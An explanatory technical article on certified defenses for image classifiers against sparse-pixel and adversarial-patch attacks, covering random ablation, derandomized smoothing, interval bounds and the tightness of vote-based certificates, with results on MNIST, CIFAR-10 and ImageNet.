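# Random ablation and derandomized smoothing against sparse and patch attacks

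## Sparse attacks, adversarial patches and certificates

An image classifier, today almost always a neural network, assigns an image one label from a fixed list. An adversarial attack alters the image so that the classifier returns a wrong label, although a person would still name the object correctly. Ablation certificates defend against attackers who can change only a small part of the image. The defender makes many copies of the image, removes most of the pixels from each, has a network label every copy, and returns the most common label. The attacker's pixels can influence only the copies in which some of them remain. If the winning label's lead is too large for those copies to overturn, the defender has a proof that no choice of values for the attacker's pixels can change the result for that image. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine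 and Feizi, 2019) gave this argument for attacks on scattered pixels. A few months later, *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) adapted it to attacks on one connected region.

### The two threat models

A threat model defines what the attacker may do. In much of the research on adversarial attacks, the attacker may change every pixel, but only slightly. In sparse and patch attacks, the attacker may change only a few pixels but can set them to any value.

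In a sparse attack, the attacker changes up to ρ pixels anywhere in the image. This is usually called an L0 attack, because the L0 distance between two images is the number of pixels at which they differ. Researchers count pixels in different ways, so published numbers can't always be compared directly. A colour pixel consists of three numbers, or channels, one each for red, green and blue. Levine and Feizi (2019) count a pixel once, however many of its channels the attacker changes. Papernot and colleagues, in an early attack paper, counted every channel separately, as did Lee and colleagues, who published a rival certificate for sparse attacks in 2019. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Lee and colleagues' median guarantee was against a change of 1, meaning one channel of one pixel. The median for random ablation was 16, meaning all three channels of 16 pixels, so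 the real gap is wider than 16 to 1.

In a patch attack, the attacker controls every pixel inside one contiguous region of bounded size. This is a more realistic model of a physical attacker, who can put a printed sticker on a road sign but can't edit single pixels inside the camera. The LaVAN attack reduced a network's ImageNet accuracy to 0% with a 42×42-pixel square on 299×299-pixel images. Patches still work on recent systems. In the experiments of *CertVLA* (2026), a physical patch cut the success rate of π0.5, a model that steers a robot from camera images, from 90% to 40%.

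Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, write the patch model down formally. Let r be a grid of the same size as the image, with 0 inside the patch and 1 everywhere else. From a clean image x the attacker can then produce any image of the form

r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x′,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and x′ is any image at all. The attacker also chooses r from a set of allowed regions, in most papers all squares of a given side at every position. The defender knows (or overestimates) the size of the patch and nothing about its place or content, whereas the attacker knows everything about the defense.

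An m by m patch is thus a sparse attack on ρ = m² pixels that must form a square. A proof that covers every sparse attack on m² pixels also covers every m by m patch, but the reverse is not true. On a 32 by 32 image, a 5 by 5 patch has 28 × 28 = 784 possible positions, while a sparse attacker can choose 25 pixels in roughly 10⁵⁰ ways. A defense that ignores the patch's shape has to guard against all of these choices, which is why Levine and Feizi got poor results when they applied their sparse certificate to patches unchanged.

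Papers usually state patch sizes as a share of the image. Most networks receive ImageNet pictures at 224 by 224 pixels, where the customary sizes of 1%, 2% and 3% are squares of about 23, 32 and 39 pixels a side. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) reports all three, and *CertMask* (2025) uses the same sizes. The 42 by 42 patch in older papers is for images of 299 by 299, where it covers 1.97%. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) uses a 32 by 32 patch on 224 by 224 images as the nearest match, at 2.04%. Two datasets of much smaller images are also common. MNIST contains grey handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. A 5 by 5 patch covers about 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image.

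### Why researchers wanted proofs

The earliest patch defenses were designed to find the patch and suppress it. Digital watermarking, by Hayes, computed how strongly each pixel affects the classifier's error and masked unusually dense regions of high influence. Local gradient smoothing, by Naseer and colleagues, damped the image wherever colours changed abruptly from one pixel to the next, as they do inside an adversarial patch. Both appeared effective against attackers who did not take the defense into account.

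In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) then attacked the two defenses, taking the clean-up step into account. Their attack adjusts the patch in many small steps, each in the direction that raises the classifier's error. For gradient smoothing, they computed that direction by differentiating through the smoothing operation. Watermarking contains a step with no usable derivative, so they computed the direction as if that step left the image unchanged. This attack was enough, even though they allowed the patch only in the corners of the image. The table gives the remaining accuracy on ImageNet.

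| Patch | Gradient smoothing, ordinary attack | Gradient smoothing, adapted attack | Watermarking, ordinary attack | Watermarking, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 × 42 | 78% | 14% | 56% | 13% |
| 52 × 52 | 75% | 5% | 49% | 8% |
| 60 × 60 | 71% | 3% | 45% | 5% |

Testing a defended classifier against one attack gives only an upper bound on its robustness, since the classifier may do far worse against the best possible attack. A certificate gives a lower bound. It is a proof, for one input, that no attack within the stated limits, including any devised later, can change the prediction.

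Papers on certified defenses report two main figures. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the defended classifier labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it both labels correctly and certifies at the stated attack size, so it can never exceed clean accuracy. For sparse attacks, an image's certified radius is the largest ρ for which it has a certificate, and the median over the test set summarizes these radii in a single number. Misclassified images count as worse than zero in that median. In Levine and Feizi's example, five images with the radii "none, none, 1, 2, 3" have a median certified radius of 1, not 2. Equivalently, the median is the largest ρ at which certified accuracy is at least 50%.

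Certified accuracy requires the true labels, so it describes performance on a test set. Xiang and colleagues say they treat it as an estimate of how robust the classifier will be in use and don't aim to guarantee anything about individual images in the wild. A certificate alone guarantees only that the predicted label is stable, and that label can still be wrong.

### The first certified defense

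Chiang and colleagues broke the older defenses, then built a provable one using interval bound propagation. Suppose the patch sits at a known position. Each pixel inside it can take any value from 0 to 1, and each pixel outside keeps its value, which is an interval of zero width. A linear layer with weights W and bias b turns intervals with midpoints μ and half-widths δ into intervals with midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|δ, where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. An activation function that never decreases is applied to both ends of each interval. The last layer gives an interval for each label's score. If the bottom of the correct label's interval is at least as high as the top of every other label's, no patch at that position can change the prediction. The defender repeats this for every position and issues a certificate if the condition holds each time.

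The intervals are loose because they are computed as if each unit in the network could reach its extreme value independently of the others, and the slack builds up from layer to layer. To get useful certificates, Chiang and colleagues had to train the network on the bounds themselves, which lowers clean accuracy considerably. The loss was small on MNIST, where they reached 98.5% clean accuracy and 91.6% certified accuracy against 2 by 2 patches. On CIFAR-10, a small network reached 33.9% clean accuracy and 24.9% certified accuracy against 5 by 5 patches, while an undefended one had 66.5% clean accuracy.

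Training was also slow because every image needed a pass for every patch position. The group tried training on only a few positions per image, chosen at random or by a helper network that guesses the worst ones. This gave weaker certificates on the same network but saved enough time to train a bigger one, which reached 30.3% certified and 47.8% clean accuracy. Training the bigger network on all positions would have taken almost 15 days. The group judged the method in its current form "unlikely to scale to ImageNet".

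Chiang and colleagues also adapted interval bounds to sparse attacks by changing only how the first layer is bounded. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change ρ of them, the input to a first-layer unit can change by at most the sum of its ρ largest weights in absolute value. Ordinary interval arithmetic then bounds the later layers. For ten attacked pixels on MNIST, interval bounds certified 86.8% of images and random ablation certified 29.2%. Ablation did better on CIFAR-10, certifying 45.0% against 25.6% for interval bounds, with clean accuracy of 78.3% against 37.0%. The MNIST gap probably slightly overstates the advantage of interval bounds, because Chiang and colleagues used a single ablation model, the one with the best median radius, at every attack size. The pattern still makes sense, because interval bounds do well where a tiny network is enough, while ablation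 lets the defender use a large one.

### Certificates by vote

Ablation allows this because its proof doesn't depend on the network's internals. An ablation is a copy of the image with everything removed except a chosen part. A special NULL value usually marks the removed pixels so that the network can distinguish them from black ones. The base classifier is the network that labels each ablation, and the smoothed classifier returns the most frequent label.

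Suppose there are ten ablations, and the attacker's pixels can appear in at most two of them, wherever the attacker puts them. In the worst case, both had voted for the winner, "cat", and the attacker changes both votes to the runner-up, "dog". "Cat" loses two votes and "dog" gains two, so the lead shrinks by four.

| Votes on the clean image (cat–dog) | Worst case after the attack | Certificate? |
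|---|---|---|
| 8–2 | 6–4 | Yes |
| 7–3 | 5–5 | Only if ties go to "cat" |
| 6–4 | 4–6 | No |

In general, let n_c be the number of ablations that the base classifier labels c, and let the hit count H be the largest number of ablations that one attack can touch. The prediction c has a certificate if

n_c > n_c′ + 2H for every other label c′.

Salman and colleagues state the condition in this form. Levine and Feizi certify slightly more cases by fixing a rule for ties in advance (the label with the lower number wins), so a lead of exactly 2H is enough when the rule favours c. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A vote of 6–4 doesn't mean that a successful attack exists, since the two ablations the patch can affect may have voted "dog" already, or the base classifier may resist every patch the attacker could place there.

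The argument holds for any base classifier and any pixel values the attacker chooses. However, the network has to classify each copy from a small part of the image, and when it can't, the votes scatter and the leading class loses its lead. Keeping more of the image in each copy makes the individual votes more accurate, but it also puts the attacker's pixels into more of the copies. Much of the work on these defenses tries to improve this tradeoff, for instance by keeping one column or block of the image instead of scattered pixels when the attack is a patch.

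Once the classifier is in use, an incoming image may already contain a patch. A certificate computed on that image covers every image that differs from it only inside one patch, including the clean original, so the original would have received the same label. But the attack has already reduced the lead. In the toy example, an image at 8–2 may arrive as 6–4, with the right label but no certificate, while one at 10–0 arrives as 8–2 at worst and keeps its certificate. In general, a clean lead of more than 4H is enough for the attacked image to be certified. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *MRCert* that voting defenses can issue such certificates with some loss of clean accuracy, while earlier defenses that recover the label by masking out the patch could not issue them for any image whose prediction the patch had changed.

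### Estimated votes and exact votes

A defender can count every vote when there are only ten ablations, but randomly chosen pixels allow far too many. The sparse defense on MNIST keeps 45 of the 784 pixels, and there are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to pick them. Levine and Feizi therefore use 1,000 random ablations to identify the leading label, then 10,000 new ones to put a lower bound on its true share of the vote. The certificate is probabilistic because, for any one image, there is up to a 5% chance that the sample overrepresents the label enough to make the bound too high.

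The hit count becomes a hit probability Δ, the chance that a random ablation contains at least one attacked pixel, and the winning label needs a share above 0.5 + Δ. If Δ is 0.2, the true share must exceed 70%, and establishing that from a sample of 10,000 takes an observed share of nearly 71%. The rule requires an outright majority after the attack because the procedure doesn't bound each of the other labels separately and treats all the remaining votes as belonging to one rival. With the same Δ, a label with 45% of the votes whose nearest rival has 3% would stay ahead even in the worst case, by 25% to 23%, but it gets no certificate.

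When the set of ablations is small enough, the defender can label all of them, which makes the certificate deterministic. This is called derandomized smoothing. Keeping one column of a CIFAR-10 image takes 32 passes through the network, one for each starting position, while random ablation takes 10,000 to 100,000. Exact counts also certify more images. When Levine and Feizi tested column ablation against 5 by 5 patches on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 50.38% with sampled votes and 57.36% with exact votes, each at its best column width. A good part of this gain may come from comparing the winning class with its actual rivals instead of requiring a majority. Sampling noise may not be the main reason, because the median radii of their earlier sparse certificates on MNIST and ImageNet stayed the same when they repeated the tests with 100,000 samples and a stricter confidence level of 99.9%.

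## Keeping random pixels against sparse attacks

In randomized ablation, Levine and Feizi's defense against sparse attacks, the defender chooses a number k and keeps k of the image's d pixels in each ablation. Each ablation uses a new set of k pixels, drawn uniformly at random from all such sets.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran had already proposed dropping random pixels in *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness* (2019), arguing that a network trained on incomplete images should be harder to fool by changing a few pixels. They tested this experimentally but gave no certificate. Levine and Feizi took their voting and estimation procedure from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), which classifies many copies of an image with random Gaussian noise added to every pixel and takes a vote. Its certificates cover small changes spread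 over the whole image. Levine and Feizi replaced the noise with ablation.

### The bound on vote shares

Let C(d, k) be the number of ways to choose k pixels out of d, and let p_c(x) be the share of all these ablations of an image x that the base classifier labels c. An attacker turns x into x′ by changing at most ρ pixels. Then for every label c,

|p_c(x′) − p_c(x)| ≤ Δ, where Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k).

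To prove this, sort the ablations by whether they keep any attacked pixel. An ablation that keeps none is identical for x and x′, so the base classifier gives it the same label both times. These ablations add equally to p_c(x) and p_c(x′), so any difference must come from the ablations that keep at least one attacked pixel. In the extreme case, none of those had the label c before the attack and all of them have it afterwards, or the reverse, so p_c can't change by more than their share of the total. There are C(d − ρ, k) ablations that avoid the attacked pixels, since all k kept pixels must come from the other d − ρ. The share that keeps at least one attacked pixel is therefore Δ. If the attacker changes fewer than ρ pixels, this share is smaller.

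If p_c(x) is above 0.5 + Δ, then p_c(x′) is above 0.5, so no other label can have as many votes. The defender applies this majority rule to the lower bound on p_c(x) from the sample.

Nothing in Δ depends on the image, the network or the values the attacker chooses, so the defender can compute it once for each ρ. The easiest way is to write the fraction as a product of ρ factors:

C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k) = (d − k)/d × (d − k − 1)/(d − 1) × … × (d − k − ρ + 1)/(d − ρ + 1).

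The first factor is the chance that an ablation drops the first attacked pixel, the second is the chance that it drops the second pixel given that it dropped the first, and so on. For MNIST with k = 45 and ρ = 8, the eight factors run from 739/784 to 732/777 and multiply to 0.622. For ImageNet with k = 1,000 and ρ = 16, the sixteen factors run from 49,176/50,176 to 49,161/50,161 and multiply to 0.725. The table also includes CIFAR-10, at the setting Levine and Feizi found best.

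| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels in the image, d | 784 | 1,024 | 50,176 |
| Pixels kept, k | 45 (5.7%) | 75 (7.3%) | 1,000 (2.0%) |
| Pixels attacked, ρ | 8 | 7 | 16 |
| Hit probability, Δ | 0.378 | 0.414 | 0.275 |
| True vote share needed | 87.8% | 91.4% | 77.5% |
| Votes needed in a sample of 10,000 | about 8,840 | about 9,180 | about 7,820 |

The ImageNet certificate covers twice as many pixels as the MNIST one but requires a smaller lead, because each ablation keeps a much smaller fraction of the image. All the factors are close to 1 − k/d, so Δ is roughly 1 − (1 − k/d)^ρ.

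### Estimating the vote

Levine and Feizi use one sample of ablations to find the leading label and a separate sample to measure its share. If they used the same sample for both, a label that got extra votes by chance would be more likely to come out on top, and the sample would overestimate its share. The lower bound on the share is the value of p at which a sample of 10,000 would produce at least the observed number of votes only 5% of the time. If all n votes are for the leading label, then pⁿ = 0.05, and the bound is 0.05^(1/n), or 0.9997 for 10,000 votes.

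The defender predicts labels with a separate procedure, also from Cohen and colleagues. It counts the votes for the top two labels and abstains if the split between them could have come from a fair coin. When only two labels receive votes, the leading label needs about 5,100 out of 10,000 to avoid abstention. With the values of k in the table, the classifier abstained on 0.45% of clean images on MNIST and 0.93% on CIFAR-10, and it never abstained on the ImageNet test images. Levine and Feizi count abstentions as errors when they report clean accuracy.

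An attacker who can't change the winning label may still be able to make the classifier abstain. The certificate covers the ideal smoothed classifier, which counts every possible ablation, but the deployed classifier uses only a sample. The attacker would push the winning label's share down to just above 50%, with the runner-up just below. Cohen and colleagues point out this problem in their own method and suggest certifying a larger margin. For ablation with 10,000 votes, requiring 0.52 + Δ instead of 0.5 + Δ would make such forced abstentions rare.

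Levine and Feizi also prove a second condition, which certifies a prediction if the lower bound on the leading label's share, minus Δ, exceeds the upper bound on every other label's share, plus Δ. They warn that bounding all the labels at once makes each bound looser when there are many classes, but this loosening seems small next to the possible gain. Suppose an ImageNet picture with k = 1,000 gets 70% of 10,000 votes for the right label and 5% for the next. The majority rule certifies 10 pixels, while the second condition certifies 18, even if the defender splits the 5% error allowance evenly over 1,000 labels. The two rules give almost the same answer when the votes are nearly unanimous, so the choice matters mainly for images on which the base classifier is less consistent.

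This sampling is slow. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) identifies the time needed for prediction and certification as the main weakness of randomized smoothing. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet picture for 100,000 noisy copies with a ResNet-50, a standard image network. Levine and Feizi used the same architecture with about a tenth as many copies, which suggests about 11 seconds per picture on the same hardware. Prediction without a certificate can be much faster. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues could label an ImageNet picture in 0.15 seconds, though their classifier then abstained 12% of the time.

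### Marking the removed pixels

To keep NULL distinct from black and every other colour, Levine and Feizi double the number of channels. A grey pixel of brightness s, from 0 for black to 1 for white, becomes the pair (s, 1 − s), so white is (1, 0) and black is (0, 1). A removed pixel is encoded as NULL, (0, 0), which can't match any real shade because a real shade's two numbers always add up to 1. Colour images get six channels instead of three, so only the first layer of the network has to change.

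They also wanted NULL to be equally far from every colour, so that the encoding would not bias the network towards treating a missing pixel as dark or light. The pairs achieve this if distance is the sum of the absolute differences in the two channels. On ImageNet they rescaled the colours before doubling the channels, so NULL was still distinct from every colour but no longer equally far from all of them.

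Levine and Feizi repeated the experiments at the best k with a much simpler encoding, and it did almost as well. They set the removed pixels to the average pixel value of the training set, as Hosseini and colleagues had done.

| | Clean accuracy, doubled channels | Clean accuracy, mean pixel | Median radius, doubled channels | Median radius, mean pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.72% | 96.27% | 8 | 7 |
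| CIFAR-10 | 78.25% | 77.71% | 7 | 7 |

They explain that the average pixel value need not be a common one. On MNIST, the mean is a dark grey that few real pixels have, so the network can still work out which pixels are missing. It could not do this in the scheme of Lee and colleagues, which replaces each removed pixel with a random value.

The certificate holds for either encoding, because the proof requires only that an ablation without attacked pixels look the same before and after the attack. Any fixed replacement value meets this requirement. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia et al., 2020), which tightened the bound, allows a median, a mean or a special symbol. A mean taken from the incoming image would break the proof, because the attacker's pixels would affect that mean and, through it, every ablation.

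### Results on three datasets

Levine and Feizi trained the base classifier on ablated images with the same k they used in testing. On MNIST, a small convolutional network with k = 45 reached 96.7% clean accuracy and a median certified radius of 8 pixels. An undefended network of this kind gets about 99% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with k = 75 reached 78.3% clean accuracy and a median certified radius of 7 pixels, compared with 93.0% clean accuracy for the same network without the defense. Hammoudeh and Lowd later trained new models with the published code and found the same two medians (*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks*, 2023).

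On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with k = 1,000 reached 61% clean accuracy and a median radius of 16 pixels, against 76.2% clean accuracy without the defense. These figures come from a random 400 of the validation images, so the accuracy is uncertain by about ±5 points. An accuracy of 61% is surprisingly good for classifying photographs into 1,000 categories from a random 2% of their pixels. But the defense lowers clean accuracy by about 15 points on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which is a large loss for protection against a handful of pixels.

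Part of the loss on CIFAR-10 came from overfitting. With k = 75, the base classifier labelled 99.3% of ablated training images correctly but only 74.1% of ablated test images. Levine and Feizi had not expected this, because the network received a new random ablation each time and there are about 10¹¹⁵ ways to choose 75 pixels from 1,024. The network memorized the training images even though it never received a whole one. One plausible reason is that training ran for 400 passes through the data, so any given pixel of an image survived ablation about 29 times. A ResNet-50 did slightly better on test images, with 75.2% correct, and scored 99.1% on training images. Levine and Feizi kept the ResNet-18 because running the larger network 10,000 times per image would have taken too much computation.

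Voting corrects some of the base classifier's errors. The smoothed classifier's clean accuracy is 78.3%, about four points higher than the base classifier's accuracy on single ablations. At k = 25, the difference is more than ten points (68.4% against 57.7%).

### Attacking the smoothed classifier

The certified radius is only a lower bound, so Levine and Feizi also attacked their MNIST classifier to see how many pixels an attacker would need to change in practice. They used the Pointwise attack from *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018), a black-box attack that uses only the classifier's answers. It turns random pixels black or white until the label changes. Then it goes through the changed pixels repeatedly, restoring each one to its original value if the label stays wrong, and stops when it can't restore any more. Levine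 and Feizi chose it partly because a vote count has no useful gradient for an attacker to follow, and partly because they could run the same code as Schott and colleagues.

The attack needed to change a median of 31 pixels to defeat the defended network, taking the best of ten runs on each image and counting an abstention as a success. It needed a median of only 9 against an undefended network. The defense's guarantee of 8 pixels against every possible attack is therefore about as large as the change this one attack needs when there is no defense.

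The number 31 is less reliable than the number 8. It comes from only 275 test images, since every query required 10,000 passes through the network. More importantly, a stronger attack might need far fewer pixels. Levine and Feizi argue that the Pointwise attack is about as strong as the L0 attack that Carlini and Wagner introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). That attack begins with every pixel free to change and repeatedly freezes the ones that matter least. It needs 8.5 pixels on average on MNIST, close to the Pointwise median of 9. But both figures are for undefended networks, so they don't show that the Pointwise attack is close to the best possible against a vote over ablations.

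Sparse attacks differ greatly in strength. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares several on an ordinary ResNet-50. When attacks could change 50 pixels, GreedyPixel reduced the network's accuracy to 42.2%, while the two strongest attacks together reduced it to 2.0%.

The comparison with other defenses is also uncertain. Schott and colleagues' defense learns a separate model of each digit and picks the digit whose model best fits the image. Levine and Feizi, citing the 2019 conference version of the paper, give the defense's median under the Pointwise attack as 16.5 pixels, or 22 when the image is first reduced to black and white. By those figures, random ablation, with a median of 31, is the most robust defense compared. The 2018 preprint gives medians of 22 and 36.5 respectively, which would put the black-and-white version ahead of ablation. That version also has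 99.0% clean accuracy but no certificate for sparse attacks.

### How k limits the certificate

A larger k gives the base classifier more pixels to use but also raises Δ. Once Δ reaches one half, half of all ablations include at least one of the attacker's pixels, and the majority rule can't certify anything, even if every vote agrees.

With 10,000 unanimous votes, the lower bound is 0.9997, so Δ must be below 0.4997. For ImageNet with k = 1,000, Δ is 0.496 at 34 attacked pixels and 0.506 at 35, so no image can get a certificate for more than 34 pixels, whatever the network. The maximum is 69 pixels for k = 500 and 17 for k = 2,000. In general, it is about 0.69 × d/k.

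| Pixels kept, k | Clean accuracy | Median radius, all images | Median radius, correctly classified images | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52.75% | 0 | 63 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 61.00% | 16 | 33 | 34 |
| 2,000 | 62.50% | 11 | 16 | 17 |

At k = 1,000, at least half of the correctly classified ImageNet pictures had a certificate for 33 pixels, which requires a vote share above 98.5%. A better network could add at most one pixel for these pictures. It could help more with the pictures that the defense currently gets wrong or certifies weakly, and these have a large effect on the median over all images. At 61% accuracy, the overall median is the radius that about 82% of the correctly classified pictures reach. At k = 500, it is the radius that 95% of them reach, so the overall median can be 0 even though the typical correct picture has a certificate for 63 pixels. Because accuracy is so close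 to 50% there and the sample has only 400 pictures, a different sample could easily have given a quite different median.

On the smaller datasets, the ceiling explains why the median radius first rises with k and then falls.

| Dataset | k | Clean accuracy | Median radius | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 | 90.3% | 3 | 26 |
| MNIST | 45 | 96.7% | 8 | 11 |
| MNIST | 70 | 98.2% | 6 | 7 |
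| MNIST | 100 | 98.8% | 4 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 68.4% | 6 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 74.2% | 7 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 78.3% | 7 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 80.9% | 6 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 85.2% | 4 | 4 |

When k is small, the largest certificate the method can give is high, but the base classifier makes too many mistakes to get near this ceiling. As k grows, the votes become nearly unanimous and the ceiling becomes the limit. On CIFAR-10 with k = 100 or more, over half of all test images reach it. The ceiling also explains much of the method's weakness against patches. A 5 by 5 patch has 25 pixels, which is more than the method can certify on CIFAR-10 for k = 50 and above. At k = 25, Levine and Feizi could certify only 13.28% of images against such a patch.

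More samples would not raise the ceilings of 69, 34 and 17 pixels for ablation on ImageNet. Even with an infinite sample and a leading label's share of exactly 100%, the certificate requires Δ to be below 0.5. Comparing that share with the other labels' actual shares doesn't help either, because the other shares are zero after a unanimous vote and the condition is again Δ below 0.5. In Cohen and colleagues' method, by contrast, the certified radius grows without limit as the leading label's share approaches 100%, so a larger sample always allows a somewhat larger certificate, although the growth is very slow.

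The remaining option is to reduce k, the number of pixels kept. To certify robustness to changes in 100 pixels on ImageNet, the defender could keep at most about 345 of the 50,176 pixels, or 0.7%, and the base classifier would have to label almost every such ablation correctly. Even with 500 pixels kept, Levine and Feizi's classifier was right on barely half of the test images.

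## How tight the sparse certificate is, and deterministic alternatives

The size of an ablation certificate depends on how the defender hides pixels, how much can be proved from the votes, and how accurate the base classifier is. Researchers have tried to improve all three, and some have given up random ablations or voting.

### Random values instead of NULL

A defender can also hide pixels by overwriting them with random values. Lee, Yuan and colleagues did this in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), a few months before Levine and Feizi published random ablation. Each channel of each pixel keeps its value with a fixed probability α and otherwise takes one of the 255 other values with equal probability. The vote over these noisy copies works as it does for ablation.

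The proof is harder than for ablation because the noise can also produce the attacker's value in a copy of the clean image. Suppose the attacker changes one channel from 10 to 200, and let β = (1 − α)/255 be the chance that the noise replaces a channel's value with any particular other value.

| Value of that channel in the noisy copy | Probability, clean image | Probability, attacked image |
|---|---|---|
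| 10 | α | β |
| 200 | β | α |
| Anything else | 1 − α − β | 1 − α − β |

The worst base classifier for the defender gives the right label to every copy with a 10, because these become rare after the attack, and to no copy with a 200. The attack then lowers the right label's share by α − β, so the share on the clean image must exceed 0.5 + α − β, which is 59.6% when α = 0.1. When the attacker changes more channels, there are more groups of copies, but the worst classifier still assigns the right label first to the copies whose probability falls by the largest factor. Adding up the groups for ImageNet takes about four days of computation for each α and each number of changed channels, but the defender can reuse the result for any network and any image of that size.

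If ablation kept each channel with probability 0.1, the required share would be 60%, almost the same, so ablation's advantage does not come from the bound. The bound even slightly favours random values, for which the required share reaches 100% only when the attacker changes every value in the image. Ablation has an absolute ceiling on the number of changes it can certify, whereas with random values the ceiling comes only from the limited sample.

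Ablation and random replacement differ mainly in how much information each copy gives the network about the original picture. Levine and Feizi calculated this for an ImageNet picture, counting its 150,528 channel values separately, as Lee and colleagues had done. To certify one changed value at a vote share of 59.6%, ablation can keep 14,521 values of 8 bits each, or 116,168 bits about the original. At the same vote share, a copy with random values keeps slightly more of the original, about 15,053 values on average, but provides only about 50,590 bits.

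The missing bits are lost because the input doesn't mark which values are genuine. If it did, keeping a tenth of the values would provide 0.8 bits per position. The uncertainty about whether a position is genuine or random is 0.47 bits, and subtracting this leaves about 0.34. The calculation assumes that every possible image is equally likely, which Levine and Feizi acknowledge is false for photographs. In a photograph, a network can sometimes detect a random value because it clashes with its neighbours, so the true loss may be smaller.

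The certificates still differ greatly. In *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, Jia and colleagues compared the methods on 500 images from each dataset, counting a pixel as changed if any of its three channels changed. They included Cohen and colleagues' Gaussian noise, converting its certificates to numbers of pixels.

| Certified accuracy | Gaussian noise | Random values | Random ablation |
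|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 pixel | 11.8% | 18.8% | 70.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 pixels | 0% | 0% | 61.0% |
| ImageNet, 1 pixel | 22.6% | 33.8% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet, 5 pixels | 0% | 7.0% | 58.6% |

This comparison somewhat disadvantages random values, because to certify one pixel, that method has to cover changes to any three channels anywhere in the image. A version that replaced whole pixels would probably do better. On MNIST, where pixels have only one channel, the median radii were 4 pixels for random values and 8 for ablation.

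### What a tight certificate rules out

Jia and colleagues also investigated whether a better proof could give a larger certificate from the same ablations. They divided the ablations of the clean and attacked images into three regions. Region A contains those that only the clean image can produce, because they include an original pixel that the attacker changed. Region B contains those that only the attacked image can produce, and region C contains those that both can produce. A makes up a share Δ of the clean image's ablations, and B makes up the same share of the attacked image's, where Δ is the hit probability.

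Suppose the right label has a share p of the clean ablations and its nearest rival has a share q. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best way to tell two probability distributions apart, identifies the worst case. The right label loses most if the base classifier has given it to everything in A, since all of A disappears in the attack. Its remaining share is p − Δ. The rival gains most if it receives everything in B, which brings it to q + Δ. The prediction is safe if

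p − Δ > q + Δ.

This is almost exactly the second of Levine and Feizi's two conditions. Jia and colleagues tightened it slightly by accounting for the fact that a vote share must be a whole number of ablations divided by the total number. There are so many possible ablations that this rounding makes a negligible difference, as they found on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Their main contribution was to prove that the condition can't be improved. For any attack that exceeds the certified radius by even one pixel, they constructed a base classifier whose vote shares on the clean image satisfy the same bounds. With that classifier, the correct label loses or ties after the attack. A certificate is tight in this sense if nobody can prove a larger radius without assuming more about the base classifier.

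The classifier in their construction gives the right label to every ablation that includes an original pixel the attacker will change, and the rival label to every ablation that includes one of the attacker's replacements, even if the other 999 pixels are untouched. A trained network is unlikely to behave like this, so its real robustness can be much greater than a tight certificate shows.

Lee and colleagues measured this gap for their own certificate, which is tight in the same sense. They reduced MNIST images to pure black and white, so that an attacker can only flip pixels. An attacker can then change one or two pixels of an image in 307,720 ways, few enough to try them all.

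| Pixels changed | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 95.4% |
| up to 2 | 77.4% | 92.6% |

For two pixels, the certificate did not cover about 15% of the test images, even though the classifier was right about them under every possible attack. Lee and colleagues also tried a much simpler base classifier, a decision tree that uses each input feature at most once, which let them compute the exact worst case. On a dataset of molecules described by 1,024 yes-or-no features, the general bound on the predicted probability was too loose by 0.36 on average for one changed feature and 0.40 for two.

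### Better estimates and top-three guarantees

The certificate is tight for given bounds on the vote shares, but the defender can still improve those bounds by estimating the shares better. Jia and colleagues bounded every label's share at once instead of using the majority rule, with 100,000 ablations per image. For attacks that change up to 5 pixels, this raised certified accuracy from 61.0% to 63.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.6% to 60.8% on ImageNet.

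The gain can be larger when the defender keeps fewer pixels and the votes are spread across classes. Hammoudeh and Lowd tuned k for the improved version and got median radii of 10 pixels on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, compared with 7 and 8 for the original. Their CIFAR-10 classifier kept 15 pixels per ablation, and its clean accuracy was 64.7%, below the 78.3% of Levine and Feizi's model.

Jia and colleagues also extended the certificate to systems that return several labels, such as an image service that lists its three best guesses. It then guarantees that the right label stays on the list. Suppose the right label has 45% of the votes, its three nearest rivals have 20%, 10% and 5%, and Δ is 20%. The right label could fall to 25% and the first rival could rise to 40%, so the ordinary certificate fails. But to push the right label out of the top three, the attacker must raise all three rivals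 to at least 25%, which takes 5 + 15 + 20 = 40 percentage points. The attacker controls only 20, so the top-three certificate holds.

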